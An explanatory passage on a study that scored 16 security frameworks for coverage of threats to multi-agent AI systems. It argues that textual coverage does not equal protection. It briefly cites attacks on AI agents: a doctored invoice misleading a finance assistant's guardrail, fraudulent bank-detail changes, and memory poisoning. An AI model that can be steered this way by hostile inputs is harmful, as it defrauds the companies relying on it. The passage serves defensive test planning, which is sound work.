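Before testing, companies often start from a published security framework, which lists risks and recommends controls. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale for how well they covered each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories. The agentic guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. It also scored highest for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office scored highest for development and operation.

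Coverage was weakest for data leakage and non-determinism, where a model may behave differently when given the same task again. Five threats had no coverage in any framework. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covered the majority of any category. That claim and the overall score of 65.3% cannot both be true on the same measure, because an average cannot be higher than all of its parts, so the score warrants some caution. Another team might also have divided the risks differently.

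Coverage measures which threats a framework's text addresses. A framework might recommend that companies verify changes of bank details, and a reviewer would rightly count fraudulent changes as covered. But a company's finance assistant is no safer until the company adopts the recommendation, applies it to every route by which the details can change, and uses evidence that an attacker cannot supply. Even then, only an attack on the finished system can show whether the check works.

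The score therefore does not mean that a company following OWASP's guidance would stop 65.3% of attacks. A company could follow every recommendation and still have a guardrail that a doctored invoice can mislead. A well-placed check in code could block that invoice even if the company had never read the guidance. Frameworks are more useful for finding gaps in a test plan. For example, a company that has tested only hostile invoices can see memory poisoning on a framework's list and test that next.
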